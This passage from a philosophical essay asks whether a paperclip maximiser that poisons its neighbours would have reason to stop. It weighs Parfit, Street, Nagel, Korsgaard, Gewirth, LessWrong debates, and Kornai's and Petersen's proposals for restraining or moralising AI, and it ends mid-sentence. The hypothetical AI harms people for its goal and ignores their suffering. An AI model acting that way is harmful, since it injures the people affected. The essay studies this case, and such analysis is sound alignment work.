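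Shemmer thinks this is circular. Sobel justifies his principle by saying that people who follow it serve their own concerns, but the dispute is about whether future concerns count now. The fact that a future concern will be mine isn't enough to make it count now, just as my birthday in ten years gives me no reason to celebrate today. Oddly, the principle would also require me to start working towards wealth now if I will one day lose all my intellectual interests and care only about money, even though I see nothing attractive in such a life. Eden Lin argued in a talk at the London School of Economics that subjectivists can't use future desires to escape the agony argument without accepting something else that is implausible.

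Sobel's principle is probably too broad, but whether it is true makes little difference in the maximiser's case. If it is true, a maximiser that will one day be in agony, and will hate it, has a reason now to avoid that agony. The neighbours will hate their pain too, but their dislike isn't one of the maximiser's present or future desires, so the principle gives the maximiser no reason to spare them. A subjectivist could therefore agree with Parfit that everyone has a reason to avoid their own future agony and still deny premise 1.

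### Ideally coherent eccentrics

Sharon Street, one of the subjectivists who reject step 2, replied to Parfit's earlier case in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). She discusses "ideally coherent eccentrics", imaginary agents with very strange values who make no mistakes of fact or logic. One is a version of the emperor Caligula who wants above all to torture people. Street thinks an agent's reasons depend on what follows from the agent's own values, so she accepts that a perfectly coherent Caligula would have reason to torture people. She argues that this is less absurd than it sounds. Philosophers describe these characters in a sentence or two, and we fill in the rest from people we know, who would nearly always be confused or in conflict with themselves if they had such values. When we describe the character in full, he seems very alien, and it is less obvious that he is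 making a mistake.

The philosopher Richard Chappell responded in a blog post, *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). He reports that Street considers two versions of the Tuesday case. In the first, the man's preferences change at midnight, so on Monday he doesn't mind scheduling an agonising operation for the next day, but on Tuesday he is desperate to cancel it. In the second, he is indifferent to pain on Tuesdays even while he is having it. Street calls this second man Indy and imagines that some quirk of evolution gives him this regular cycle. On Tuesdays he feels as detached from his pain as a Buddhist monk walking on hot coals. His choice of the Tuesday operation looks quite sensible, because he won't suffer much.

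Chappell thinks Indy does not fit Parfit's example. If someone locked Indy in a dungeon without a calendar, he could notice one morning that he no longer minded pain and work out that it must be Tuesday. His preference follows a real difference in how the pain feels, which Parfit meant to exclude. Chappell proposes a third reading, in which the man's psychology is the same every day and his preference is about Tuesday as such. If this man mistakes a Tuesday for a Wednesday, his pain that day feels as bad as ever.

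Suppose we then offer Indy a choice between two kinds of suffering. On Tuesday, a machine will give him the complete experience of intense suffering, if necessary by making him believe that it is Wednesday. Or it will give him only moderate suffering on Wednesday. If Indy chooses the moderate suffering, he was never really indifferent to suffering on future Tuesdays. If he chooses the intense suffering, he no longer seems reasonable.

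Chappell's objection to Indy is convincing, but his own reading isn't quite Parfit's either. Parfit says that throughout every Tuesday the man cares in the normal way about what is happening to him, so his preferences change at midnight. Chappell sets this version of the man aside because he raises a further question. On Monday he treats his Tuesday self almost as another person whose pain doesn't count, so we may be reacting to something like cruelty rather than to a failure of reason. It matters which, because the maximiser treats its neighbours in the same way.

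Chappell ultimately relies on the judgment that the man who chooses intense suffering still seems irrational. Most people will share it, but Street could say that the judgment reflects what *we* care about, and no thought experiment seems able to rule that out. Her own method of describing a strange agent in detail has a similar weakness, since we may stop calling the agent irrational simply because we have got used to it.

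The paperclip maximiser is a clear example of an ideally coherent eccentric, since it meets the four conditions on preferences and has only one goal. Some philosophers deny that a fully coherent agent could be immoral. Julia Markovits argues in *Moral Reason* that immoral action is necessarily incoherent, which would rule out a coherent Caligula even if all reasons depend on the agent's own attitudes. Sobel (2016), in *Is Subjectivism Incoherent?*, praises the clarity of her argument but tries to find where it fails.

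### Whether pain shows that it is bad

A more direct argument for premise 1 starts from pain itself. Someone who puts a hand on a hot stove seems to learn more than that they want to take it away. Rachels (1998) argues that severe pain gives the sufferer evidence that it is bad in some way. He extends this to all unpleasant experiences, which he thinks are unpleasant because of what they are like, not because of the desires or emotions that come with them.

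Neil Sinhababu develops a similar idea in *The Epistemic Argument for Hedonism*. People can be wrong about what causes an experience, but they are fairly reliable about what it is like. Someone who looks at a lemon can tell from the experience itself that the yellow is bright, and Sinhababu thinks people can tell that pleasure is good and pain is bad in the same way. He thinks most other ways of forming moral beliefs are unreliable because they lead to such wide disagreement. Sharon Hewitt Rawlette, in *The Feeling of Value* (2016), goes further and says that badness is a quality of certain experiences. If she is right, pain would be bad even in a universe where nobody had any opinions about it.

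This argument requires painful experiences to share some felt quality that we could recognise as bad. Parfit (1984) denies that they do in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*. A burn, a bout of nausea and a bereavement feel quite different from one another, and he thinks they are alike in that the person having them wants them to stop. Tastes support the same view. Parfit loves cold showers, which other people hate, and many people can't stand the squeak of chalk but don't mind other squeaks of nearly the same pitch. He doesn't think any of these people are mistaken. In *Pain for Objectivists*, Sobel (2005) argues that nobody has yet plausibly explained such reasons of taste without appealing to desires. If pain works like this, then when we burn a hand we may be noticing only how much we dislike the feeling.

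### What evolution explains

Street raised another doubt in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), which argues against the view that some things are valuable or bad independently of anyone's attitudes. She starts from the claim that natural selection has greatly influenced what people value. We think pain is bad and children are worth protecting partly because ancestors who thought so left more descendants. People who believe in independent value can say that natural selection didn't tend to push us towards the truth about value, but then it would be a remarkable coincidence if our values were correct. Or they can say that our ancestors survived because they could detect the truth about value. Street thinks this is bad science. An animal that pulls its paw out of the fire survives because it avoids the burn, whether or not burns are bad.

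Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, explain the general form of such arguments with an example based on one from the philosopher Richard Joyce. You believe baobab trees are native to Australia, and then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief could still be true by luck, but you no longer have any good reason to hold it, because the pill would have made you believe it whether or not it was true.

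Pain looks like the best counterexample to Street's view that all value depends on attitudes, since it seems obvious that agony is bad. Street replies that "pain" could mean two things. It might mean a certain kind of sensation, whatever the person having it thinks of it. Then the original problem returns, because it would be a coincidence if natural selection had made us dislike exactly the sensations that really are bad. Or it might mean a sensation that the person takes as a reason to make it stop. Then it is no surprise that pain is bad for that person, but its badness depends on their attitude.

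Parfit accepts something close to the second answer, since he thinks that a sensation nobody disliked wouldn't be bad. Premise 1 can survive this, because it requires only that the reason not to cause pain doesn't depend on what the agent *causing* it wants. The neighbours' pain could be bad because the neighbours hate it, and still give the maximiser a reason to close the factory. Street would deny that it gives the maximiser a reason, but her argument about the word "pain" shows only that somebody's attitude makes pain bad, and the neighbours have that attitude.

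Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer answered the wider argument in 2012. They accept that evolution casts doubt on many of our values, including the egoist's conviction that one's own good matters more than anyone else's. But they argue that evolution can't explain the principle that everyone's good matters equally, since making sacrifices for complete strangers doesn't give people more descendants. In their view, we accept this principle through our ability to reason, which evolved because it was useful for other things and also lets us do mathematics that never helped anyone survive.

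If they are right, evolution doesn't undermine the kind of principle premise 1 needs, one that covers the suffering of strangers. But the principle doesn't specify what is good or bad for people. To apply it to the factory, we also have to know that pain is bad, and that is one of the beliefs natural selection explains most easily. The natural answer is that we know pain is bad from having felt it. The reply to Street therefore seems to need the argument from how pain feels, which is open to the objection that when we feel pain, we may only be noticing that we dislike it.

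Dale and Saad argue that these arguments matter for machines, even though machines have no evolutionary history of their own, because many researchers want to give advanced AI systems human values. If evolution shaped those values without regard to whether they were correct, the machines would inherit the same errors. Dale and Saad find arguments against all our values at once the least plausible, but they take narrower ones seriously, such as those against our attachment to retribution or our preference for our own species.

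They also point out that such an argument could change an AI system's values even if the argument is unsound. Suppose engineers build a machine that protects people from pain only because it believes pain is objectively bad. If it then reads Street's paper and finds it convincing, it might stop protecting them, even if Premise 1 is true.

Discovering that it wants paperclips only because of a programmer's whim or an accident of training would not give a pure maximiser reason to doubt its goal. The discovery about the pill undermines a *belief* about baobab trees, but a pure maximiser doesn't need to believe that paperclips are valuable, and learning the origin of its utility function doesn't change the function. On Street's view, it would also have no mistake to correct. Dale and Saad compare that view with how we think about etiquette. If people had developed different attitudes to table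 manners, different manners would have been correct, and nobody would have been getting anything wrong. In the same way, a creature with a different origin could have different values without making a mistake, and the maximiser's values would be about paperclips.

### Whose pain it is

The man with Future Tuesday Indifference, the man in the agony argument and Shemmer's mountaineer all ignore pain that they themselves will feel. They seem irrational in large part because the person who makes the choice will also be the one who regrets it. In Plan A, the neighbours suffer, and the maximiser may never feel anything, so it may never wish it had chosen differently. Everyone could have a reason to avoid their own agony without having any reason to avoid causing it in others, so the claim that they have the second reason needs a separate argument.

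Parfit recognised this in 1984. He describes a man who cares greatly about everyone who lives within a mile of his home and very little about anyone further away. The man gives generously to flood victims just inside that line but doesn't help those a mile and a quarter away. Parfit calls this irrational, because the distance is no reason for caring less. But of someone who doesn't care about others at all, he says only that this, "though deplorable, may not be irrational". By that standard, a maximiser could be irrational if it poisoned the people on only one side of a street, but might not be if it poisoned everyone on both sides.

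Parfit describes a stronger view, on which reason requires everyone to care about morality and the needs of others. People would then have a reason to help even if they had no desire to, and the maximiser would have a reason to stop. Parfit says this view is compatible with his theory, but he leaves the question open because it is controversial.

Chappell has another argument, about pain in others. In *Subjective Prohibitions* (2010) he finds the agony argument fairly persuasive but more ambitious than it needs to be, since it also counts against nihilists, who think that there are no reasons at all. He suggests looking instead at what subjectivism implies people have reason to do. Suppose that torturing a puppy would best satisfy Bob's desires. Subjectivism then implies that Bob has most reason to torture it, and that he would be making a mistake if he let it go. Nihilists don't have to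 accept anything so awful.

A subjectivist has to say that the maximiser has no reason to spare the neighbours and most reason to choose Plan A, since reasons come from desires and it desires only paperclips. It would then be failing as a rational agent if it gave up 10,000 paperclips to prevent 1,000 days of severe pain. That is very hard to believe, but rejecting it doesn't establish premise 1. We could reject it by denying that wanting paperclips gives anyone a reason to make them, as Raz denies that a murderer's goal gives him a reason to poison his victim. The maximiser would then have no reason to make paperclips, but it might have no reason to spare the neighbours either.

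Even if premise 1 is true, the maximiser might not be irrational. Parfit (2001), in *Rationality and Reasons*, says that facts give us reasons, whereas the rationality of what we want and do depends on what we believe. If a glass contains poison and I don't know it, I have a reason not to drink from it, but I'm not irrational if I do. Similarly, a maximiser that didn't know its neighbours could feel pain might have a decisive reason to close the factory without being irrational for keeping it open. Only a maximiser that knew about the pain, and knew that pain matters, would be failing to respond to a reason it was aware of.

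Parfit's arguments make subjectivism look less secure, because it is hard to believe that someone has no reason to avoid agony just because he doesn't currently mind the prospect. This weakens the main ground for rejecting premise 1, but it doesn't show that the premise is true. To show that, we need to be fairly confident that the neighbours' pain is a reason for the maximiser too. So far the best evidence for this is that most of us find it obvious, but natural selection and a human upbringing would probably have made it seem obvious even if it were false.

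### What a subjectivist can say against the maximiser

Subjectivists can still disapprove of the maximiser. Bernard Williams, who thought that people's reasons must connect with something they already care about, discussed a man who treats his wife badly and doesn't care. Williams denied that the man must have a reason to treat her better. But he pointed out that we can still call the man ungrateful, selfish, brutal and many other things, though we shouldn't call him irrational.

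The same is true of the maximiser. To call it dangerous is to predict what it will do to anyone whose atoms it can use. "Cruel" fits if the word covers indifference to suffering as well as enjoyment of it, though "callous" may be better, since the maximiser takes no pleasure in the neighbours' pain. A subjectivist can also say that Plan A is terrible for the neighbours, and that they and anyone who cares about them have strong reason to sabotage the factory. Although Street's Caligula has coherent values, we can lock him up to protect the people he would torture, without first proving that he has made a mistake.

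Those who accept premise 1 will think this is incomplete, because it explains why we should stop the maximiser but not why the maximiser should stop. A subjectivist will answer that an agent that wants only paperclips has no reason to stop, and that calling it irrational only expresses how much we dislike what it does.

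## Whether objectivity requires impartial concern

If Parfit's agony argument works, the neighbours have a reason to want the factory closed, because its poison hurts them. According to premise 2, the maximiser has a reason to close it too, and wanting paperclips doesn't cancel that reason. One commenter in the 2013 thread tried to get this conclusion out of the idea of rationality alone:

1. To make as many paperclips as possible, the agent has to be rational.
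2. To be rational, it has to care about rationality, and therefore about objectivity.
3. Objectively, there is nothing special about the agent or about paperclips.
4. So a rational agent can't go on favouring paperclips.

The commenter described this as Kantian, after Immanuel Kant, who thought that reason by itself requires anyone who has it to be moral.

Other participants objected to the second step. The maximiser does need accurate beliefs and good plans, but it can value them only as means to making more paperclips. If it does, it has no reason to let objectivity overrule that goal.

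The bigger problem is between the last two steps. When asked, the commenter defined "objectivity" as basing beliefs on evidence and not thinking something true just because you want it to be. That is objectivity of belief, but the conclusion requires objectivity of concern, which means favouring nobody's ends over anyone else's. An agent can have the first without the second. For example, a football fan can know that his team is mediocre and that he supports it only because he grew up near the ground, and still want it to win without being wrong about anything.

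The reply in the thread was that the maximiser's desire for paperclips is a brute fact and doesn't depend on a belief that they are special. The commenter objected that wanting something implicitly treats it as valuable, and that "special to the maximiser" is a merely subjective claim. But everyone, including the maximiser, can agree that paperclips matter to the maximiser and not to the neighbours. The maximiser can believe this and every other truth about paperclips and still pursue them.

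The same dispute came up in the comments on another LessWrong essay, *Arguments against the Orthogonality Thesis*. One commenter wrote that there is no logical basis for favouring oneself, but none for not doing so either. Another disagreed, saying that one is not objectively more important than other people and so shouldn't believe that one is. The usual answer is that beliefs have to fit the evidence but desires can be arbitrary. The second commenter complained that this assumes the orthogonality thesis. The complaint is fair, because if some things objectively matter more than others, perhaps desires can be mistaken too. But then the argument needs premise 1, or something like it, because objectivity of belief is not enough.

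Even if the maximiser had to stop favouring paperclips because they aren't special, it would lose a reason to run the factory without gaining a reason to protect the neighbours, who aren't special by that standard either. Giving everyone's suffering equal weight is impartial, but so is giving it all no weight, which is what the maximiser already does. In the example of the two plans, it ignores pain whoever feels it, and it can ignore its own. It doesn't favour itself as a producer either. It counts a paperclip the same whoever makes it, and it would let a rival melt it down if the rival could make more paperclips that way.

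### Nagel's burn ward

Premise 2 therefore needs a claim about suffering in particular. Philosophers call a reason agent-relative if it refers back to the person who has it, like a mother's reason to look after *her* child. An agent-neutral reason is one that everyone has. Thomas Nagel argues that pain gives people agent-neutral reasons to stop it.

In *The limits of objectivity*, Nagel imagines a man in hospital with severe burns, among other people with the same injuries. The man understands why his own pain gives him a reason to take a painkiller, and why his groaning neighbour's pain gives the neighbour a reason to take one. But he is puzzled about how the neighbour's pain could give *him* any reason to want the neighbour to have one, a question Nagel calls crazy.

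In *The View from Nowhere*, Nagel (1986) considers his own pain from outside, as one event in the world. He concludes that it "ought not to go on, whoever is having it", and not merely that it would be reasonable for the person in pain to want it to stop. The thought that the pain is his was never part of what made it seem bad, so it seems just as bad when he leaves that thought out.

Rachels (2002), in *Nagelian arguments against egoism*, calls this the Argument from Dissociation and examines it with several others he finds in Nagel. An ethical egoist holds that my pain doesn't in itself give you any reason not to torture me. Rachels says this view may seem monstrous, but he asks what evidence we can offer against it and calls egoism "wickedly hard to refute".

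An egoist can accept Nagel's description of what pain is like and explain it differently. Someone who looks out of the window and says "it's raining" doesn't name a place because only one is in question, but he doesn't mean that it is raining everywhere. Similarly, people in pain may think of it as bad, without adding "for me", because they can feel only their own pain. Leaving out those words doesn't show that the pain is bad from everyone's point of view.

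Nagel's patient is also much closer to agreeing with him than the maximiser is. The patient already accepts that his own pain gives him a reason, and only has to be persuaded that it gives other people one too. A maximiser that has never felt pain would first have to be persuaded that pain gives anyone a reason, and it couldn't learn this from its own experience. That doesn't count against Nagel's conclusion. If pain ought not to go on, that is true even if a particular listener can't follow Nagel's argument, just as a colour-blind person can be wrong about which wire is red.

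Nagel doesn't think that all reasons are agent-neutral. A man who wants to climb Kilimanjaro may have a good reason to do it, although his wish gives the rest of us little or no reason to help him. Making paperclips could likewise give the maximiser a reason of its own, but that reason would have to compete with its reason not to cause pain. The climber's ambition doesn't make it all right to ignore an injured man on the path. So if Nagel is right about pain, he supports both halves of premise 2. That support is only as strong as the judgment about the burn ward, which most people share but which an egoist rejects and a maximiser would have no experience to support.

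### Sidgwick's egoist

The English philosopher Henry Sidgwick wanted to show that reason requires people to care about everyone's happiness, but he came to think he couldn't prove it. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), he considers an egoist who claims that his own happiness is good from the point of view of the universe. We can ask him why the universe should prefer his happiness to anyone else's. But an egoist can avoid this question by saying only that *he* ought to pursue his own happiness. Sidgwick thought it common sense that the difference between one individual and another is real and fundamental. He couldn't see how to prove that it isn't also fundamental to what each individual should ultimately aim at.

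The argument from the 2013 thread has the same limits. It would count against a maximiser that thought paperclips made the universe better, since there is no evidence for that, but not against one that makes paperclips without any opinion on the matter.

The maximiser's position is stronger than that of Sidgwick's egoist, because it doesn't rely on the difference between individuals. The egoist already thinks his own happiness is worth pursuing. If someone proved to him that this difference doesn't matter, he would have to care about other people's happiness as well. The same proof wouldn't require the maximiser to care about anyone's happiness, because it doesn't think even its own is worth pursuing.

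### Korsgaard on acting for reasons

Kantians begin with reasoning rather than with pain. *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* (2018) argues that if I think certain reasons justify what I do, I have to accept that they would justify it for anyone they apply to. So if I lie because it is convenient, I am deciding that everyone should lie when it is convenient. My reasons then have to be consistent with the assumption that everyone who has them acts as I do. A liar's reasons fail this test because he needs other people to keep believing what they hear.

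A paperclip maximiser easily passes this test. It poisons the neighbours because doing so leads to more paperclips, and it would welcome everyone acting on that reason. If we instead described its reason as "this serves my terminal goal", it would have to accept that the neighbours are justified in destroying the factory for the sake of their own goals. But it doesn't have to think of its reason in those terms.

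Christine Korsgaard made a more ambitious attempt in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996). People can step back from a desire and ask whether to act on it. To answer, they need some idea of who they are, such as a mother or a doctor, that gives them reasons. They can't stop being creatures who need reasons, even if they give up most of these roles. Korsgaard argues that anyone who values anything must therefore value being such a creature, which she calls their humanity. She extends this to other people by arguing that reasons are public. Nothing could be a reason for only one person, she argues, just as no word could have a meaning that only one person could understand.

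Korsgaard also thinks that Nagel's distinction between agent-neutral and agent-relative reasons isn't the best way to explain why values have a claim on us. She holds that values are "intersubjective" rather than subjective or objective, which means that they depend on the relations between people. On this view, a neighbour who shouts at the maximiser to stop is making a demand, rather than reporting that the universe contains something bad, and a reasoning creature that understands the demand already has a reason to respond to it.

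The maximiser can reject Korsgaard's argument at two points. First, a person who asks whether her goals are worth pursuing may have to find something that makes them so, but the maximiser can pursue paperclips without asking this or thinking that they are worth anything. It therefore isn't committed to valuing whatever gives them their worth. Second, it can understand the shouting as information about what the neighbour wants and might do next. Korsgaard needs to show that understanding someone's reason means sharing it, but people often seem to understand reasons they don't share. For example, a chess player can see why his opponent wants to move the bishop without wanting it to move.

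In 1999, the philosopher Allan Gibbard objected to Korsgaard that it seems possible to conceive of a thoroughly coherent Caligula who wants as much suffering as possible. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, finds the objection serious enough that he doesn't rest his own case for moral machines on her argument.

### Gewirth's argument from acting to rights

Alan Gewirth, an American philosopher, tried to get to morality from something that hardly any agent could deny, namely that it acts for purposes. Shortened a little, the argument of his book *Reason and Morality* (1978) goes like this:

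1. I act voluntarily for some purpose.
2. That purpose is good, in the sense that I value it enough to act on it.
3. Whatever my purposes are, I need freedom and well-being to achieve them.
4. So my freedom and well-being are necessary goods for me.
5. So I have a right to them, and other agents ought not to interfere with them.
6. I have this right just because I am an agent with purposes.
7. So every agent with purposes has the same right.

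Gewirth's Principle of Generic Consistency requires agents to respect the freedom and well-being of others as well as their own. He thought an agent who denied it would contradict itself.

The maximiser can accept the first four steps. "Good" in the second step means only that the agent values the purpose. "Well-being" means roughly being in a fit state to act, which for a machine might only require a power supply and working parts. A maximiser needs those, and it also needs to be free from confinement.

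Most critics reject step 5. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre objected that needing something is different from having a right to it. A burglar, for example, needs darkness, but nobody owes it to him. *If You Can Understand This Essay, Then You Have Moral Rights* says that MacIntyre and Bernard Williams both misrepresented Gewirth. Gewirth himself explains that the right in step 5 isn't yet a moral one. In *Can Utilitarianism Justify Any Moral Rights?*, he calls it "prudential", since the agent bases the claim only on what it needs for its own purposes. The right becomes moral when the agent has to admit that others can make the same claim. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* explains that the agent claims the right just because it has purposes it wants to achieve, which is true of the others too.

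It is hard to find a meaning of "right" that commits the maximiser to both steps. If the claim in step 5 means only "my purposes require that nobody interferes with me", the maximiser has to admit that its neighbours' purposes require that nobody interferes with *them*, but it can admit this and still poison them. If the claim means that others really ought to leave the maximiser alone, the generalisation does imply that it ought to leave its neighbours alone, but it doesn't have to make the claim in the first place. It can protect its factory with walls and guards without claiming that anyone ought to do anything.

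Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, translated Gewirth's argument into formal logic and had a computer check it. The proof works, but they had to add premises that Gewirth hadn't stated. One is that if something is possible and necessarily good for an agent, it ought to come about. Another is that if something ought to come about, it ought to be possible. Since interference makes an agent's freedom and well-being impossible, it follows that nobody ought to interfere.

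The conclusion depends mostly on the first added premise. In the formal version, goodness is always relative to some agent, but the "ought" is not. The premise also applies to every agent. A maximiser that accepted it would already accept that the neighbours' freedom and well-being ought to be protected because the neighbours need them, which is very nearly the conclusion. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller say they don't aim to defend Gewirth's theory, but their proof is useful because it shows what an agent has to accept before it is logically required to accept more.

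Why should an agent claim what agents *in general* need, rather than what its own purposes need? *Gewirthian Prudence, Generic Agency, and Moral Rights* (2024) answers that a prudent agent has to identify with the role of an agent as such, because it wants to succeed in whatever it does, and not only as a book collector or a carpenter. That is plausible for people, who change their careers and hobbies and want to keep their options open. The maximiser wants to succeed only as a maker of paperclips and has no other options to keep open. *Williams’ False Dilemma* points out, against Williams, that nobody can be the particular agent they are without being an agent. The maximiser can accept this, since it doesn't follow that it cares about being an agent.

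Even if the argument worked, it would protect purposes rather than prevent suffering, while Premise 2 is about anyone who suffers. The argument would still cover the neighbours, because they can't do much to pursue their purposes while they are in agony. It would cover the cow in Jane's hamburger only if cows count as agents with purposes, and a newborn baby is a difficult case as well.

### Kornai's plan to restrain machines

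In *Bounding the impact of AGI*, Kornai (2014) proposed using Gewirth's argument to make artificial agents safe. He compares it to the theorem that nobody can construct a square with the same area as a given circle using only a ruler and compass. We therefore know in advance that no machine will ever do it, however clever it is and whatever its utility function. Kornai thinks that if someone turned Gewirth's argument into an equally secure proof, it would bind every machine capable of following it and "trump" the orthogonality thesis for those machines.

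The comparison with squaring the circle fails because that task is impossible, whereas a machine that tries to poison its neighbours may well succeed. The proof would show only that the machine contradicts itself in doing so. Kornai admits that the pain of self-contradiction is fairly mild and that people live with it all the time, for instance when they think "I know I shouldn't, but" over a slice of cheesecake. He also worries that machines might not recognise humans as agents with purposes, just as people used to think of goldfish as automata with three seconds of memory.

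Kornai responds to the first worry by suggesting we look for a second theorem, that no system of reasoning could be more powerful than its rivals without also proving Gewirth's principle. Agents that respected the principle would then have an evolutionary advantage, and could restrain the ones that didn't. He calls these remarks speculative, and they have a gap even if someone finds the theorem. It would show that the most powerful reasoners can *prove* the principle, but a maximiser could prove it and still open the factory.

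Kornai, Bukatin and Zombori (2023) call this "Hume's problem" in *Safety without alignment*, a later version of the proposal. They imagine a machine with one part that makes deductions and another that maximises some quantity, and ask which part should control the other. They don't think there is an easy answer, and suggest testing different designs in a sealed environment where the machines can only prove theorems. If engineers put the deductive part in charge and it deduced Gewirth's principle, the machine might well follow it. But then they would have built a machine that gives up paperclips when it proves that it should, so paperclips wouldn't be its only terminal goal.

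### Declining to be an agent

Korsgaard and Gewirth both try to find moral requirements in what it is to be an agent. Philosophers call this general approach constitutivism because it looks for norms that partly constitute action. The rule about how bishops move partly constitutes chess in the same way, since you can't reject it and still be playing chess.

In *Agency, shmagency*, Enoch (2006) imagines someone who accepts everything the constitutivist says about agency and is unmoved by it. If nobody counts as an agent without aiming at what Korsgaard describes, this person is happy to be a "shmagent", who does things very like actions but lacks that aim. To show that the shmagent is making a mistake, the constitutivist has to give a reason for being an agent rather than a shmagent. That reason can't come from the rules of agency, because the shmagent is asking why anyone should follow them.

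The most common reply is that one can't opt out of agency. Someone who asks "why should I be an agent?" is asking for a reason, and asking for reasons is itself something agents do. Other constitutivists think this reply concedes too much. They hold that the nature of agency can give agents reasons even if there is no further reason to be an agent. *The Shmagency Question* (2015) argues that philosophers on both sides have misunderstood where the authority of agency's norms comes from, and have therefore greatly overestimated Enoch's objection.

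The reply about asking for reasons works well against a philosopher who plays the shmagent in a seminar. It works less well against a paperclip maximiser, which doesn't ask anyone why it should be an agent and would stop listening if the answer didn't help it make paperclips. The maximiser needs only to predict, plan and act on its plans. If anything that does this is an agent, the maximiser is one, and constitutivists still have to show that planning commits an agent to morality. If an agent must be something more, such as a creature that has to find its own ends worth pursuing, the maximiser may not be one. Constitutivists then can't accuse it of breaking the rules of agency, even though it still poisons the neighbours.

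### Whether there is a self to favour

In the 2013 thread, David Pearce offered another argument against partiality, which denies that there is any self to be partial to. At any moment, each of us seems to be the centre of the universe. Pearce calls this the "egocentric illusion". Natural selection gave it to us because it helped our ancestors spread their genes. I can know about my own experiences more easily than yours, but Pearce doesn't think this makes mine more important. On his view, an ideally rational agent would correct for the illusion as it would for any other distortion of perspective.

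Another participant, IlyaShpitser, said that favouring some preferences over others might make him "a bastard" but not irrational. Pearce's best argument in reply was to ask whether someone who steals from his own pension fund is an even bigger bastard, or irrational. IlyaShpitser answered that it was nobody else's business which preferences he included. Most of us would call the thief irrational, even though his older self is a different centre of experience forty years away, whose poverty he can't feel any more than he can feel a stranger's.

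The commenter khafra answered that we call this theft stupid only because we treat a person as one agent over a lifetime. We could instead treat each moment of a life as a separate agent, or all sentient beings as a single one, or call the left hand a thief for catching a coin that the right hand threw. khafra thought that treating each person as one agent wasn't arbitrary, because individual people can make enforceable contracts and reproduce, and agents that can do these things outcompete the rest.

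Pearce replied with an example of two slave-owners. Jill frees her slaves because she recognises that their preference for freedom is stronger than her preference for comfort. Jane recognises this too, but keeps hers because they can't force her to free them. Pearce asked which of them is ideally rational, and whether khafra was describing rationality or just power. That seems a good question, since winning doesn't show that an agent had the best reasons. But khafra also argued that other people's preferences can't affect what an agent does unless something connects them to its planning. Evolution made such a connection in humans, whereas the maximiser has none by definition. This helps predict what the maximiser will do, but doesn't settle what it has reason to do.

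*Arguments against the Orthogonality Thesis*, whose author goes by Jonatas, takes Pearce's idea further. It argues that personal identity is an illusion and that your later selves are related to you in the same way as any other creature. It says this would follow from either open individualism, the theory that there is only one subject, who is everybody, or empty individualism, the theory that there are only momentary experiences and no lasting subjects. On either theory, Jonatas argues, a superintelligent being would see that it had no grounds for favouring itself and would take everyone's good and bad feelings into account. Jonatas allows that a creature might give its own experiences perhaps 5% more weight, because it can't be certain that anyone else has any.

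Both theories are controversial, but either one, if true, would be a problem for an egoist who wants to avoid only his own pain. If he is the same subject as everyone else, their pain is also his. If there is no self, he has no special reason to protect the person who will wake up in his bed tomorrow, so he can either care about everyone or stop caring about that person too. The maximiser doesn't have this problem, because it has no concern for its own feelings to extend to others. Even if it turned out to be the same subject as all its neighbours, it would give their pain the same weight it gives its own, which is 0.

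A commenter called Carl made a similar point, that we can write programs whose preferences are about the outside world and have nothing to do with pleasure or pain. Jonatas accepted that such machines might not be conscious, and might have to infer that good and bad feelings exist by watching living things. He said that they might otherwise deny that there are moral truths, and supposed that they would then have no logical reason to act one way or another. But the paperclip maximiser may be such a machine, and it would still act to make paperclips.

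### Petersen's threads

Petersen has the most careful argument of this kind, and he builds it specifically for the paperclip maximiser. He starts from the difficulty of saying what a paperclip is, and doesn't assume that the machine cares about its feelings. Do staples count, or paperclips in a computer simulation, or paperclips 20 nanometres long, which couldn't hold any paper? Programmers couldn't settle all such questions in advance, so the machine would have to learn what its goal is.

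It seems impossible for a machine to correct its own goal. If it does so by some further standard, that standard seems to have been its real goal all along. Without such a standard, the change is arbitrary and the machine hasn't learned anything. Petersen replies that people fill in vague goals by looking for coherence, adjusting their aims and beliefs until everything fits together and treating no part as beyond revision. He thinks a machine could do the same, and that this would blur the line between choosing means and choosing ends.

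A coherent plan also has to fit with what the agent will want later. Petersen illustrates this with the version of Future Tuesday Indifference in which the preferences change at midnight. Street calls this agent Hortense. She has to hire thugs to drag her to the operation she booked, and she seems more like two people in conflict than one person with an odd preference.

Programs can copy themselves, merge and swap memories, so for software there may be no answer to which later agent is *you*. Petersen borrows Bostrom's suggestion that we might sort such agents by their shared goals, into "teleological threads". A maximiser has to cooperate with its successors in the thread, whether they are later versions of itself or separate descendants. Petersen adds that it must also consider its predecessors' goals, because it got its own goal from them. These predecessors include its designers, who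 presumably wanted paperclips that somebody could use, and who got their goals from other people. Because no sharp line separates these agents, the machine ends up looking for coherence among everyone's goals, which Petersen thinks plausibly just is ethical reasoning.

The weakest step in the argument is the one from what the designers meant to what they want. A machine that is unsure whether staples count as paperclips has good reason to study the people who built it, but it studies them as evidence about its goal. A lawyer does the same when reading the minutes of parliament to find out what a statute means, and doesn't have to adopt the politicians' other ambitions. If the machine finds that "paperclip" means a piece of bent wire that can hold paper, it may have to leave some paper in existence, and possibly some people to use it, but it doesn't have to care whether those people are in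 pain.

Shared goals also unify a thread, so it includes only those who share them. The maximiser cooperates with its successors because they will make paperclips. If one of them came to prefer staples, the maximiser would treat it as Hortense treats her Tuesday self. The neighbours, who want clean air, have even less claim to belong. Petersen answers that while an agent is still learning its goal, there is no fact about which thread it belongs to, only many goals to reconcile. That may be right, and it makes the learning period important for anyone who builds such a machine. But an agent that is still learning doesn't yet have making the most paperclips as its only terminal goal. Once it does, it no longer has the uncertainty that gave it a reason to consider other people's goals.

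Petersen himself puts the chance that superintelligent machines would automatically be ethical at about 30%. He also allows that engineers might be able to specify a paperclip exactly, by its alloy, shape and range of sizes, and that this simple goal might be enough to get a superintelligence started. In that case, he writes, "we would still be in serious trouble".

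## Whether understanding suffering would move the agent

Even a maximiser whose engineers had specified its goal exactly would have a lot to learn about the neighbours it poisons. According to premise 3, a capable enough agent would come to know what suffering is and that it matters. David Pearce goes further. He thinks that nobody could fully understand agony and go on causing it for the sake of paperclips. In the 2013 thread he wrote that anyone who isn't profoundly disturbed by torture "simply hasn't understood it". His argument has three steps:

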